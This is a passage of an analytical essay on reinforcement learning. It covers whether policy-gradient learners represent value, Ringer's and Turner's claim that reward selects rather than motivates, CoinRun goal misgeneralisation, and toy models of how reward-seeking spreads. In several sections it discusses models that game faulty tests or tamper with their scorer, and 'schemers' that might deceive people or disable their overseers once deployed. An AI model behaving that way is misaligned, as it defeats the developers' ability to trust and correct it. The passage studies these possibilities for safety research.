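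The group average of 0.25 estimates the model's chance of getting this question right, which is what a critic would have supplied. GRPO removes the stored value but still estimates an expected return, starting afresh for every group. This closely fits Fox and Loewenstein's description of a volatile value.

Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that dividing by the standard deviation makes a simplified form of GRPO increase 2 arcsin(√ρ) rather than ρ, where ρ is the model's chance of answering a question correctly. On that scale, an improvement from 10 to 20 per cent counts about 1.4 times as much as one from 50 to 60 per cent. Someone who studied the updates might infer that the trainer cares more about hard questions, but the extra weight is a by-product of the division.

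### Is an observed return an evaluation?

The fumbling rubbish robot shows that REINFORCE doesn't need to represent the expected return. The robot's expected return was 0.215, but each update uses only the return from a single episode, either 0.62 or −0.19, and the software never contains 0.215 or anything close to it.

A statistician can correctly call 0.62 an estimate of 0.215, in the same sense that one roll of a die is an estimate of its mean, 3.5. But the software only adds up rewards to get 0.62. It doesn't treat the sum as an estimate by comparing it with other returns or correcting it when the next episode goes badly. "Judgement" seems the wrong word for that sum, although it does fit the definition of a single-use return estimate, and the argument from selection covered such estimates from the start.

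Fox and Loewenstein argue more generally that value appears in every method because the aim of maximising expected return is defined in terms of value. That explains why Q(s, a) appears in the theorem. But a system can follow a rule without representing the quantity that explains why the rule works. The two-button automaton, for example, never computed the payoff rates that explain its improvement.

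They also point out that value in the usual sense exists only under certain assumptions, such as indifference to risk. An animal that prefers a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing isn't maximising expected reward, so ordinary action values don't describe its aim. A policy-gradient method can still work in such cases if something scores the whole run, even if nobody can divide the score among individual actions. The learner then needs a measure of success but not a value for each action.

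### Traces instead of values

Some learning rules handle delayed rewards without adding them up. They use an eligibility trace, a fading record of which parameters contributed to recent actions.

The choice between A and B illustrates this, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a step size of 0.1. After the learner chooses B, REINFORCE waits for the reward of 10, computes a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10, or 9, and multiplies it by the step size and the slope, 0.5. This raises the preference for B by 0.1 × 9 × 0.5, or 0.45. A trace-based rule stores the slope next to the preference as soon as the learner chooses. One step later, this trace has faded to 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. When the reward arrives, the rule raises the preference by 0.1 × 10 × 0.45, again 0.45. The trace-based rule never computes a return, but it gives the same total change as REINFORCE as long as the policy's parameters stay fixed until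 the end of the episode, because the two methods add up the same products in a different order.

Baxter and Bartlett, in *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent*, describe a method related to REINFORCE that can learn from one continuous run of experience, so it doesn't need episodes with a clear end. Like that method, the pole-balancing actor used traces. When it ran without its critic, it learned directly from failures without any estimate of value, though it learned badly.

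Fox and Loewenstein acknowledge in a footnote that trace-based methods don't represent value directly. They add that a mathematical transformation can recover the value, and that these methods haven't been popular in behavioural research. Neither point shows that learning needs a value. Someone could also calculate the return from a video of the episode, but that doesn't make the video an evaluation. And if a trace-based method works, it is a counterexample even if few behavioural researchers use it.

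The traces do show that the argument from selection overlooked delayed reward. A score is enough when reward immediately follows an action, but when reward comes later, the learning process also needs a way to connect it with earlier actions. It can do this without a stored value, either by recording the episode and adding up the rewards or by keeping a fading trace of the actions. It can also store predictions of value and use them to pass value back to earlier actions.

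### Where the agent ends

The remaining disagreement is about which parts of a system count as the agent. Fox and Loewenstein say that a policy-gradient agent is more than its policy network, and that both kinds of agent are "entire algorithms for updating, manipulating, and using these networks". By that definition, the agent in GRPO compares its answers with one another. If the agent is only the language model, the comparison happens outside it.

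| System | Number that guides learning | What holds the number | Does the policy use it to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MENACE | Beads to add or remove after the game | The operator | No |
| Robot trained with REINFORCE | Observed return | Training software, for one update | No |
| Pole balancer with critic | Prediction for each region | The critic, across trials | No |
| Language model trained with GRPO | Score relative to the group | Training software, for one update | No |
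| Office robot that ranks movements | Value of each movement | The robot's own network | Yes |

For engineered systems, the agent can reasonably be defined with or without the training software, as long as the speaker doesn't switch definitions partway through an argument. If the agent includes the training software, it may be true that "the agent evaluates its answers", but it doesn't follow that the model people later chat with has opinions about its answers.

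An experimenter supplies a rat's pellets, but nobody outside the rat adds up returns, records its movements or updates its connections. If rats learn by anything like REINFORCE, they must do all of this themselves. This is why Fox and Loewenstein want scientists to count the whole algorithm when they ask which model of an animal is simpler. A policy-gradient model may have fewer parameters to fit, but the animal would have to remember entire sequences of states, actions and rewards, whereas a value-based learner can update after each step and then forget that step.

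Their point rules out saying that an animal's evaluations belong to some outside trainer. But an animal could still learn by traces, with no estimate of value inside it. A connection between two nerve cells might stay marked briefly after it was active, and become stronger if a chemical signal arrived before the mark faded. According to Politis and Licata, the 1983 pole balancer drew on a similar idea, A. H. Klopf's hypothesis that each neuron adjusts itself to receive certain inputs more often, which is close to Thorndike's guess about the instincts of nerve cells. A rat that learned by traces would have the whole learning algorithm in its head, but nothing in it would estimate how good pressing the lever was. Only experiments can settle whether real brains work like this, and Fox and Loewenstein consider the evidence for stored values in the brain weaker than researchers once believed.

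## Whether a trained policy is rewarded or only selected

If "the agent" means the policy alone, the reward never reaches the agent in most policy-gradient training. In 2022 Sam Ringer and Alex Turner each published an essay that builds on this fact to argue that learning doesn't depend on wanting reward. Both also predict what trained systems will and won't want.

### Ringer's argument

*Models don't get reward* begins with a common worry about chatbots that learn from human approval. People sometimes approve of answers that deceive them, models want approval, and so models will learn to deceive. Ringer thinks the claim about wanting misdescribes the training, and argues roughly as follows:

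1. During training, the policy acts for a batch of episodes without receiving any score.
2. Separate software then scores the episodes, and a learning rule changes the parameters so that high-scoring actions become more probable.
3. The policy therefore never gets the reward.
4. So reward selects parameters and does not work as an incentive. If training produces a goal, that goal will not be to get more reward.

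Ringer asks readers to imagine that the model is conscious. It would wake up with no memories, act for a while and fall unconscious, then wake again with slightly different inclinations. Training dogs the same way would mean asking a hundred of them to sit, breeding from those that do and killing the rest. Eventually the dogs would sit on command, though none had ever received a biscuit.

The description of training is accurate for the usual arrangement, but the comparison with dog breeding is less exact. Breeding keeps or discards whole animals, whereas a policy-gradient rule adjusts one network, changing each parameter according to how it contributed to the action. This is closer to the way a biscuit changes the connections in a single dog's brain. Unlike the network in the usual arrangement, however, the dog also tastes the biscuit, so it can remember biscuits and look for where they are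 kept.

Ringer's conclusion about goals is too strong. A policy can represent reward without receiving any. A robot's camera might show the scorer's display, and a language model may have read about how companies train language models. Either system could form an idea of reward from this information, and training could then strengthen behaviour that uses the idea. Ringer does allow that training could produce a model with an internal goal that correlates closely with the overseer's score, and that such a model might deceive people to achieve its goal.

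There are therefore two worries about deception. People may approve of deceptive answers by mistake, which makes deception more probable even if the model has no motive for it, or training may give the model a goal that deception helps it achieve. Ringer suggests testing any argument in this area by rewriting it without the word "reward" and checking whether it is still convincing.

### Turner's three claims

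Ringer was restating part of Turner's essay, which makes separate claims about what reward is, what reward functions represent and what trained systems will want.

Turner defines reward as whatever triggers an update that gives certain computations more influence over behaviour, so he calls it a "cognition-updater" instead. Few people would dispute this as an account of policy-gradient methods, and it stays close to the REINFORCE formula. But it can't be used to predict anything about what a finished network will do.

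Turner claims that reward functions usually work more like a reinforcement schedule, an experimenter's plan for which responses will bring food, than like a measure of how good each outcome is. Reward shaping, which means rewarding a learner for steps towards a goal, supports this. An engineer who gives the rubbish robot 0.1 for touching a cup does so to make touching frequent enough for binning to happen at all, not because she thinks a touched cup is a tenth as good as a binned one. But the 1 for a binned cup usually matches what the engineer wants, so a single reward function can both reflect a preference and work as a schedule.

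The most controversial claim is the prediction that systems trained this way won't generally come to value reward for its own sake as their main aim. Turner's reasoning for the rubbish robot is roughly this:

1. Reward strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action.
2. Early in training, those computations are about rubbish, for example "if the rubbish detector is active near the centre of view, reach".
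3. Training therefore makes the robot pursue clean floors, and does not strengthen thoughts about reward, because the robot has none to strengthen.
4. Later the robot may understand that a button delivers reward. Pressing it would train the robot to care about the button, which would leave rubbish on the floor, so the robot leaves the button alone.

Turner gives a human parallel. When someone eats pizza with friends, the taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the meal, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". The thought of activating their reward circuitry would be strengthened only if they were already thinking it.

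Someone might ask why the robot's early thoughts wouldn't be about reward. Turner replies that, if the robot works in a blue room, one might as well ask why they wouldn't be about keeping the walls blue. This is a fair answer for a robot whose network starts from random numbers, but not for a system that begins training with a concept of reward. Turner later accepted that language models may be such systems.

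The prediction about the button requires much more of the robot than the rest of the argument, because the robot must foresee how an update would change its aims and must prefer its present ones. This preference is an attitude in the strict sense, so Turner explains the learning mechanistically but relies on an evaluative description of the resulting robot. A simpler robot that bumped into the button would become more likely to bump into it again. For that case, Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can model what the button does.

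Some theorems guarantee that, under certain conditions, a reinforcement learner ends up with the policy that earns the most reward. Turner answers that these conditions never hold in practice, because the learner would have to try everything. A robot that did so would soon destroy itself. Taken literally, such a theorem would also imply that a person must end up crossing the world for cocaine, since the drug's high value would spread back, step by step, to wherever the person is now. Training therefore doesn't have to produce a reward-maximiser, though it might.

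### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, the video game in which a program learned to run right, to test how well agents cope with levels they haven't seen. The character starts at the far left and the coin lies at the far right, with deadly obstacles in between. The only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin. A level ends when the character gets the coin, dies or uses up 1,000 time steps.

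Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), trained agents on levels where the coin was always against the right-hand wall, then tested them on levels where it was in a random place the character could reach. The agents could still get through a level, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end. The researchers counted these runs separately from runs in which the character died or got stuck, because dying or getting stuck would show only a lack of skill.

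On the training levels, scoring the network for touching the coin would give each episode the same number as scoring it for reaching the right-hand end, so the rewards could not favour one behaviour over the other. Which one the network learns depends on what it can pick up most easily.

A made-up policy with two weights shows how a habit of moving right could outgrow one of moving towards the coin. Suppose a successful episode takes 100 steps and the coin is in view for the last 10. One weight makes moving right more likely at all times, while the other does so only when the coin is visible on the right. After a successful episode, a policy-gradient rule strengthens the first weight at all 100 steps and the second at only 10, so the general habit of moving right grows about ten times as fast at first.

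*CoinRun* (2023) compared a trained agent with a program that chose at random among moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. The trained agent did only 3.63 per cent better, and learning to avoid monsters and lava could explain the difference. In one level the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in plain view behind it.

Varying the coin's position during training changes the result. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. The larger the share of these levels, the less often the agents ran past the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original finding, then spread the training coins evenly over the rightmost 20 per cent of the level, which was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere in a level.

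Ringer recalls first thinking that the agent wanted the coin during training and wanted the right-hand side during the test. On the selection account, the agent did not change between training and test. Training had selected for both reaching the coin and running right, and the test separated the two behaviours.

The CoinRun agent may have the goal of reaching the right-hand end, and the term "goal misgeneralisation" implies that it has acquired some goal. The result is better evidence against reward-seeking than against having a goal, since an agent that sought reward and knew where it came from would have gone to the coin. But an agent that has never received a score as input has little chance to find out where reward comes from, so CoinRun can't show what a better-informed system would do.

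### Learners that take in reward

Turner's restriction to policy-gradient methods without a model of the environment excludes many systems, including planners. AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at the board game Go, searched through possible continuations before each move. It favoured moves with a high estimated chance of winning, plus a bonus for moves it had explored less. The estimate combined a network's predictions with the results of games that the program quickly played to the end. AlphaGo was rewarded for winning during training, and it also used its estimated chance of winning to choose moves.

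Other networks receive a target return as an instruction. A decision transformer learns to imitate recorded behaviour, and one of its inputs is the return wanted from the rest of the episode. If a user asks for a high return, it produces the kind of actions that went with high returns in its training data. Some of its behaviour may not depend on the requested return. In one small grid world with a wall to the agent's left, information about the surroundings pushed the network towards going forward or right before the requested return had entered the calculation.

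A designer can also feed past rewards to a policy that learns by REINFORCE. Suppose the designer trains a network without inputs on the two-button task until it always presses left, then freezes its parameters and swaps the payoffs. The network will keep pressing left. Now suppose the designer uses the same update rule to train a network with a memory on many such swaps, and includes each past reward among its inputs. Even with its parameters frozen, this network may press left a few more times without success after a swap and then change to the right.

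Ringer's observation that policies don't get reward has exceptions, such as the network with a memory, but a policy that does get reward may still not want it. A one-line program could do something similar to the network by repeating its last button press if that press was rewarded and switching buttons if it wasn't. This program receives reward and uses it as evidence about the buttons.

Turner points out that most people don't try to stimulate their brain's reward system directly, and explains that reward has taught them to care about other things, such as dogs, which they would neglect if they did. Critics have also objected to this comparison with people on the grounds that human brains contain much besides reward learning. The fear of death and the wish for one's children to succeed, for example, don't seem to come from reward alone. If that is right, people's lack of interest in reward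 is weak evidence about a network that has learned mostly from reward.

Turner's comparison with evolution is better. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but it didn't produce people whose main aim is to spread their genes. This refutes the general rule that selecting for something produces creatures that want it. However, for nearly all of human history nobody had the concept of genetic fitness, so there were no deliberate fitness-maximisers for selection to favour. The comparison is therefore weaker for a system that already understands how its training works.

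### When aiming at reward pays

Getting the reward and doing the intended task always coincided during training in CoinRun, but in other tasks they diverge. Suppose a coding model must pass ten automated tests, one of which is faulty and accepts only a wrong answer. A model that solves the problem properly passes nine, while one that aims at the score also writes in the wrong answer for the faulty test and passes all ten. Critics of Turner's essay argued that training will therefore tend, over time, to favour systems that choose actions by the reward they expect, provided those systems understand their situation well enough.

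Turner's defenders can answer that training strengthens only behaviour that occurs. If the model never writes in the wrong answer, it never gets the extra point. Both arguments are sound, so the outcome depends on which behaviours occur during training and how often they are rewarded.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from December 2025, offers a way to compare these possibilities. It treats a system's decisions as the product of many "cognitive patterns", which are any computations inside the system that affect its behaviour. A pattern gains influence when training makes it affect action probabilities more strongly or in more situations. A motivation is a pattern that favours whichever actions it predicts will lead to some result, X, and the essay calls it an X-seeker.

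"Motivation" here loosely describes what the system does with its inputs, so even a tendency to close every bracket in a piece of code counts. The essay doesn't claim that the network has a part that corresponds to a motive or a belief. This usage is close to Dennett's intentional stance, so the model can't show that a network has attitudes in the stricter sense.

The essay's main principle is that patterns spread when they cause behaviour that leads training to select them. A causal graph makes this easier to apply. For a coding model, a simplified version looks like this:

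actions → tests passed and grader's approval → reward → influence in deployment → long-term power → long-term goals

"Deployment" is the period when people put the finished system to work. To judge how well a motivation will do, one finds X on the graph and asks whether pursuing X competently would also increase the motivation's influence in deployment. Three very different kinds of motivation come out equally well:

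| Motivation | What it pursues | Why training favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | Reward in the current episode | Reward is what gives a pattern influence |
| Schemer | Something that influence makes possible, such as power or a vast number of paperclips | Scoring well is a means of getting into deployment |
| Patchwork of habits | Passing tests, pleasing the grader and satisfying faulty tests, each where it pays | The habits together earn the highest reward |

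All of these motivations would pass the faulty test. Developers usually want a model to be motivated to follow their instructions, but that motivation would not pass, so flawed scoring puts it at a disadvantage. Developers can fix the scoring, or they can change the instructions to permit whatever the scoring rewards, so that an obedient model scores just as well.

Some motivations are harder to classify because how well they do in training depends on what the model can do. Suppose a model wants to raise the reward recorded in a log file. If it edits the file without changing the reward that the learning rule uses, the motivation gains no influence. If it can't edit the file, the best way to raise the recorded reward is to pass the tests, and training then strengthens the motivation.

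A May 2026 clarification of the model explained why the distinctions matter even though the behaviour in training is the same. After deployment, a schemer might try to disable the people and systems that oversee it, while a patchwork of habits might behave much as before. The clarification also acknowledged that the original essay left out what happens when a system reflects on its own aims, which might matter more than anything in the graph.

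Some other systems closely resemble reward-seekers. In January 2026, *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, used "fitness-seeker" for any system that pursues influence in deployment or a close cause of it. A return-seeker would choose each action for the return that follows it, since that return is what strengthens the action. If the only reward comes at the end of the episode and there is no discounting, the return at every step equals that reward, so a return-seeker behaves just like a reward-seeker.

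An influence-seeker would do whatever keeps it in use, even if that meant less reward. Redwood Research suggests that an "honest test" could distinguish it from a reward-seeker. Developers would truthfully offer the system a high reward for doing something harmful or useless in a sealed-off setting. A reward-seeker would accept, as Turner's "reward optimizer" would, while an influence-seeker would refuse because the developers might then retrain it. The test fails if the system doesn't believe the offer, and training a system on its answers could teach it to disbelieve such offers.

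### What breaks the tie

When several motivations earn the same reward, other influences determine which one the model learns. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* calls these influences "implicit priors". One is a language model's earlier training on text. Another is a bias towards simplicity, which may favour reward-seekers and schemers because a single goal that applies everywhere might take fewer parameters than a large collection of habits. A bias towards speed favours habits, because they need no reasoning about distant results.

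Some people argue that schemers are more likely because there are far more possible long-term goals than kinds of reward-seeking. As one reader of the essay objected, counting goals doesn't show this unless we also know how likely a network is to acquire each one. Many rules would have fitted the CoinRun training levels, yet several groups of researchers found agents following much the same one.

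Redwood Research gives another reason to expect fewer schemers. A schemer needs a rule such as "seek reward because it serves my long-term goal, and stop when it doesn't". If training never includes a case where the second half applies, the circuitry for that half may degrade, leaving a plain fitness-seeker.

These considerations point in different directions, and nobody has measured how much each of them counts. A simple mathematical model does show, however, that the starting point can matter a great deal. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, which a research group published in July 2026, considers a policy that chooses between options by the softmax formula. On average, policy-gradient training changes the preference for each option by

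step size × probability of the option × (its reward − average reward)

Suppose a model completes a task from a wish to help 10 per cent of the time and from a wish for reward 5 per cent of the time, and otherwise fails. Success earns 1 and failure 0, so the average reward is 0.15. With a step size of 1, the changes are:

| Option | Probability | Reward | Change in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success from wish to help | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 × 0.85 = +0.085 |
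| Success from wish for reward | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 × 0.85 = +0.043 |
| Failure | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 × (−0.15) = −0.128 |

Both motives earn the same reward, but the more common one is strengthened twice as much because training samples it more often. Its lead keeps growing, and Geodesic proves that this always happens in the idealised version of the model. If the starting probabilities were swapped, the wish for reward would come to dominate, and the success rate during training would be the same. In practice, training relies on random samples, so chance can also decide which motive dominates when both start out equally likely, as it could with MENACE's beads.

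Geodesic also considers a case with unequal rewards, in which an honest method works on 80 per cent of tasks and a cheat always works. If the cheat starts out rare, the model learns the honest method first. With enough further training it switches to the cheat, because the cheat's average reward is 1 rather than 0.8. Making the cheat rare at the start therefore delays it in this example but doesn't prevent it.

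### A toy model of when reward-seeking spreads

Real systems train on many tasks at once, and a general strategy of working out what earns reward might carry over from one to another. *Physics of RL*, an essay from March 2026, builds a mathematical model of this. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. Let p be the share of attempts that do, s their average reward, and l the average reward of the others, which rely on skills specific to the task. Then

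average reward = p × s + (1 − p) × l

Each of the three quantities lies between 0 and 1 and depends on an underlying parameter through the usual S-shaped function. If training moves each parameter along the slope of the average reward, the rates of change are:

parameter behind p: p × (1 − p) × (s − l)

parameter behind s: a × p × s × (1 − s)

parameter behind l: b × (1 − p) × l × (1 − l)

The constants a and b stand for how easily the model learns each skill. The formula for p has the same form as the one for the two-button automaton. Reward-seeking becomes more common while s is greater than l, and less common once l is greater than s. If p starts small, nearly all the practice goes to the task-specific skill, so l soon catches up with s.

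Training in many environments can change the result. The essay assumes that a change in one environment partly transfers to others. If the environments are alike and a fraction c of each change transfers to every other environment, then with N environments the parameter moves 1 + (N − 1) × c times as fast as with one.

For example, suppose reasoning about reward occurs in 1 per cent of attempts at first and earns 0.6 on average, while other attempts earn 0.4. Let a and b equal 1, and let half of each change in the tendency to reason about reward carry over, while the skills themselves don't transfer. Working through the equations gives these results:

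| Environments | Speed compared with one environment | Share of attempts that involve reasoning about reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Barely rises above 1 per cent, then falls |
| 100 | 50.5 | Peaks at about 1.2 per cent, then falls |
| 1,000 | 500.5 | Passes 50 per cent before l catches up with s, then approaches 100 |

The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to take over. With these numbers, a starting share of 0.1 per cent would need roughly ten times as many environments as a share of 1 per cent. *Physics of RL* reports a similar pattern in its simulations, where plotting the starting share against the number of environments needed gives a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes. It concludes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely.

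That conclusion depends on reward-seeking starting with an advantage on average, and on the tendency transferring at least as well as the task-specific skills. The model also assumes that either approach could eventually earn a perfect score, that progress in one doesn't help the other, and that training covers all the environments at once. The essay calls several of these assumptions unrealistic. It proposes testing the model on language models whose starting tendencies and skills researchers have set.

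One reader noticed that reasoning about reward takes no effort in the model. If it did, and added nothing to what the model could already do, training would be unlikely to preserve it. The same reader pointed out that a skill can be widely useful without being reward-seeking, since arithmetic probably transfers between many tasks too.

A further objection is that the model's p measures only how often a system reasons about reward. It doesn't measure what the system would do with access to its scorer, which has to be found out separately. A policy that never plans could tamper with its scorer once by accident, earn a high reward and become more likely to do it again. Another policy could plan far ahead to raise its score without ever considering tampering.

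## The mental vocabulary of reinforcement learning texts

The sentence "the agent tries to maximise its reward" could apply to both the accidental tamperer and the far-sighted planner. Reinforcement learning texts use sentences like this about every learner they discuss, even ones as simple as the two-button automaton. The sentence might describe the task someone has set, the learning rule or the trained policy, and the wording often doesn't show which.

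### The standard textbook

Many people first learn about reinforcement learning from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (second edition, 2018), which has the same title as the 2024 survey. Most of the phrases below come from the textbook's chapters *Introduction* and *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. The last is a line that Abel and colleagues quote from the book.

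| Word | Phrase | What happens in a policy-gradient method | Inference the word invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | "The learner and decision maker is called the agent" | A function gives action probabilities, and a rule changes the function | It acts on its own behalf |
| Goal | "All reinforcement learning agents have explicit goals" | A program scores each step | The policy represents what it is for |
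| Reward | "the agent receives a numerical reward" | The number scales a change to the parameters | The recipient enjoys it or wants more |
| Seek | "that the agent seeks to maximize over time" | Changes that tend to raise the score accumulate | It looks ahead for reward |
| Prefer | "must prefer actions that it has tried in the past" | Actions that scored well become more probable | It compared its options and judged them |
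| Try | "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives" | The average update points towards higher scores | If one route to reward closed, it would look for another |

Sutton and Barto qualify some of these words. In *Introduction*, they call goals "explicit", meaning that the agent can judge its progress from what it senses directly, as a refinery controller can measure how much petroleum the plant is producing. This condition is weaker than requiring the agent to contain a description of the goal, but a REINFORCE robot may not meet even this one, because its policy may never sense whether the cup landed in the bin.

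The same chapter gives an evaluative account and, a few lines later, a mechanistic one. It first describes maximising total reward as the agent's "sole objective". It then compares reward to pleasure and pain, but limits the comparison to biological systems. Finally, it explains that low reward after an action may change the policy so that it selects a different action in future. This last statement accurately describes the learning rule.

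*Finite Markov Decision Processes* uses the terms "agent", "environment" and "action" where engineers would write "controller", "controlled system" and "control signal", because the former are "meaningful to a wider audience", according to a footnote. The mathematics is the same either way, but few people would ask what a controller wants, so the choice of word affects which questions seem natural.

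Legg and Hutter (2006) also note in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* that renaming the parts of their framework turns it into control theory. They define an agent as any function that takes the history of observations, rewards and actions and gives the next action, and they describe its goal as "simply to maximise the amount of reward it receives". In one of their examples, the environment gives a reward of 1 when the agent outputs 1 and no reward when it outputs 0. One of the agents they compare outputs 0 or 1 at random for ever. Its rewards don't affect what it outputs, yet by their definition its goal is to maximise reward, so "goal" in this framework can only mean the standard by which someone measures the agent.

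### The reward hypothesis

The best-known statement of the link between goals and reward is what Sutton called the reward hypothesis, which Taha dates to 2004 in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that everything people mean by goals and purposes "can be well thought of as" maximising the expected sum of a number that the agent receives.

The reward hypothesis could mean that a designer can express any goal as a reward, or that anything with a purpose is maximising some signal. Only the second claim is about what happens inside a learner. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly what the first claim requires. In Abel and colleagues' summary, a goal is a set of preferences between outcomes, and a reward function captures the goal if it ranks agents in the same order as the preferences do. A reward that depends only on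 the current situation and action can do this if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, and the fifth concerns time.

The first axiom, completeness, requires that for any two outcomes, a person either prefers one or considers them equally good. Someone who thinks that happiness and justice, or a walk on the beach and breakfast, have no common measure breaks this axiom, so no such reward can fully represent what they want. Another axiom rules out some attitudes to risk.

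Even when all five axioms hold, the result only covers what a designer can express as a reward. In CoinRun, the reward for touching the coin expressed what the designers wanted, but the network trained on it learned to run to the right instead of to the coin.

### Klopf's hedonistic neuron

The language of pleasure predates Sutton and Barto's textbook, which quotes a 1948 report by Alan Turing describing a "pleasure-pain system". When the machine reached a configuration for which it had no action, it chose one at random and recorded it tentatively. "Pain" was just a label for a stimulus that erased the tentative entries, and "pleasure" for one that made them permanent.

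A. Harry Klopf, the researcher to whose memory Sutton and Barto dedicated the textbook, meant more by them. Klopf's ideas led to the project on which the two began working together, and they describe the idea that they took up in 1979 as "a learning system that wants something". Klopf (1972), in *Brain Function and Adaptive Systems*, started from an analogy between brains and societies. If the two work alike, then a neuron resembles a person. Aristotle held that people aim at happiness in everything they do, so a neuron must be a hedonist too. Klopf admitted that this reasoning was less than rigorous, and went on to give it a physical meaning. Depolarisation, a change in voltage that brings a neuron closer to firing, would count as pleasure, and hyperpolarisation, the opposite change, as pain. The learning rule that resulted has three steps:

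1. A neuron fires, then waits for a few hundred milliseconds or more.
2. If further depolarisation follows within about a second, the excitatory connections that made it fire become more effective.
3. If hyperpolarisation follows instead, the inhibitory connections that were active when it fired become more effective.

The rule involves only voltages, timing and the strength of connections, and anyone could program it without an opinion about whether cells feel anything. Klopf sometimes marked the mental words as figurative. A 1983 review of *The Hedonistic Neuron*, his later book, quotes a preface in which neurons "seek" excitation and "avoid" inhibition, with both verbs in quotation marks. But in 1972 he made the literal claim that a neuron undergoing depolarisation "is elementary pleasure". The learning rule doesn't support this claim, since it would work the same way if the claim were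 false.

Klopf's use of "hedonist" for both neurons and animals also makes a gap in his argument easy to miss. He concluded that because neurons are hedonists, the animals they control are hedonists too. In physical terms, the premise is that each neuron adjusts its connections in a way that tends to bring it more excitation. It doesn't follow that the whole animal acts to maximise its neurons' excitation, because one neuron's firing can inhibit others.

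### Wishful mnemonics

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, called names of this kind "wishful mnemonics". He criticised programmers who named a program's main loop "understand" and then assumed that the loop did some understanding. He suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implemented part of understanding. A programmer could also name it after what it does, such as finding where paths through a network of nodes intersect. McDermott objected to naming routines by their purpose when achieving that purpose is the unsolved problem, but not when programmers already know how to achieve it.

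Turner's essay *Dreams of AI alignment* makes the same complaint about current terms, including "agent", "reward", "optimal" and even "learning". A less obvious example is "discount rate", which suggests that the trained network will itself care less about the distant future.

Loose vocabulary has misled even trained specialists. Sutton and Barto report that the neural network pioneers Rosenblatt, Widrow and Hoff wrote of rewards and punishments around 1960, although their systems learned from examples labelled with the correct answer. Many researchers of the time apparently believed they were studying reinforcement learning when they were not. Sutton and Barto think this confusion partly explains why work on genuine trial-and-error learning became rare in the 1960s and 1970s. These researchers misidentified the type of algorithm they had built, which is a different mistake from attributing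 desires to it.

### Taking the word "reward" out

Ringer's test, which is to rewrite an argument without the word "reward", gives different results for two familiar warnings.

The first is Sutton and Barto's advice in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* not to reward a chess program for taking pieces, since it "might find a way" to take them while losing the game. That sounds like cunning. Suppose a designer gives 1 for a win and 0.2 for each capture, without discounting:

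| Way of playing | Captures | Result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick attack | 1 | Win | 1.2 |
| Hunting for pieces | 8 | Loss | 1.6 |

The argument can be restated without the word. The update strengthens moves in proportion to a number, and this number is larger after the program hunts for pieces and loses than after it wins quickly. Hunting will therefore tend to become more common, provided the program already plays both ways at least occasionally. The warning still holds, but the original wording left out this condition.

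The second warning starts from a remark by Legg and Hutter that, given complete control over its rewards, "the perfect agent could simply give itself constant maximum reward". This is true by definition, because they rank agents by how much reward they get. It is tempting to extend the remark to trained systems:

1. The agent's goal is reward.
2. A clever agent takes the most effective means to its goal.
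3. The most effective means to reward is to control the scorer.
4. So a clever agent will try to control the scorer.

If we replace "reward" with Turner's term "cognition-updater", the first premise becomes "the agent's goal is to have its cognition updated". That no longer sounds like part of the meaning of "reinforcement learning", and it needs evidence. The argument fails as it stands, but its conclusion may still be true of some systems, since training could reinforce an interest in the score when that interest leads to higher scores. One reader of *Dreams of AI alignment* similarly replied that a particular argument about the risk of AI accidents didn't depend on the suggestive use of "reward", although the word might still influence how people took the argument.

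### When the learning rule doesn't maximise reward

Nota and Thomas (2019) show in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that "maximises reward" can be false even when it refers only to the learning rule.

The exact formula for the slope of the discounted return uses the discount factor, γ, in two places. It shrinks each reward in the action value according to how long after the action the reward arrives, and a separate factor of γᵗ shrinks the whole update for an action taken at step t. Most implementations and the usual way of writing REINFORCE keep the first discount but leave out the second.

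Nota and Thomas's first example has two forks. At the first, one choice leads on to the second fork and the other ends the episode with nothing. At the second, one choice pays 1 and the other pays nothing. Let p and q be the probabilities of making the better choice at the first and second forks, with a separate parameter for each. Without the outer discount, the average updates are proportional to:

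first parameter: γ × p(1 − p) × q

second parameter: p × q(1 − q)

If these were the slopes of a hill, the total climb between two points would be the same by every route. The table gives the total climb when p and q each go from 0.2 to 0.8, one after the other.

| γ | Raise p, then q | Raise q, then p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 + 0.48 = 0.60 | 0.12 + 0.48 = 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 + 0.48 = 0.54 | 0.12 + 0.24 = 0.36 |

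When γ is 0.5, the two routes give different results, so the updates are not the gradient of total reward, discounted reward or any other quantity. Nota and Thomas prove that this holds in the example for every γ below 1.

A rule can work well without following a gradient, but this one fails badly in a second example. A single parameter sets the probability p of choosing left at every step, and γ is 0, so each action gets credit only for the reward that immediately follows it.

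| | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| First reward | 1 | −1 |
| Second reward | −2 | 2 |
| Third reward, which depends on the second choice | 100 | −100 |
| Total | 99 | −99 |

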